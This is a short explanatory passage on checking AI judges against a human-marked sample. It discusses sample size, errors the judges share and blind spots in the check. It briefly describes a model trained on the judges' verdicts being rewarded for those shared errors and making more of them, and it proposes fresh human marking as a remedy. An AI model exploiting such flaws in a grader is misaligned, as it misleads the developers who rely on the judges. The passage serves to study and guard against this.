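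The procedure can't detect errors that the people who marked the sample also made, because it counts those errors as correct verdicts. It also provides no evidence about tasks unlike the sample. The sample has to be large, because with only 200 marked answers, A and B would both be wrong on about 11 and A and C on about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Once the judges are in use, nobody checks the 30 errors that A and C share, because the two judges agree on them. If the developer trains a model on the judges' verdicts, the model will earn approval for those errors and may start making more of them. To notice this, she would need people to mark a fresh sample of the model's answers after each round of training, including answers on which both judges agree.
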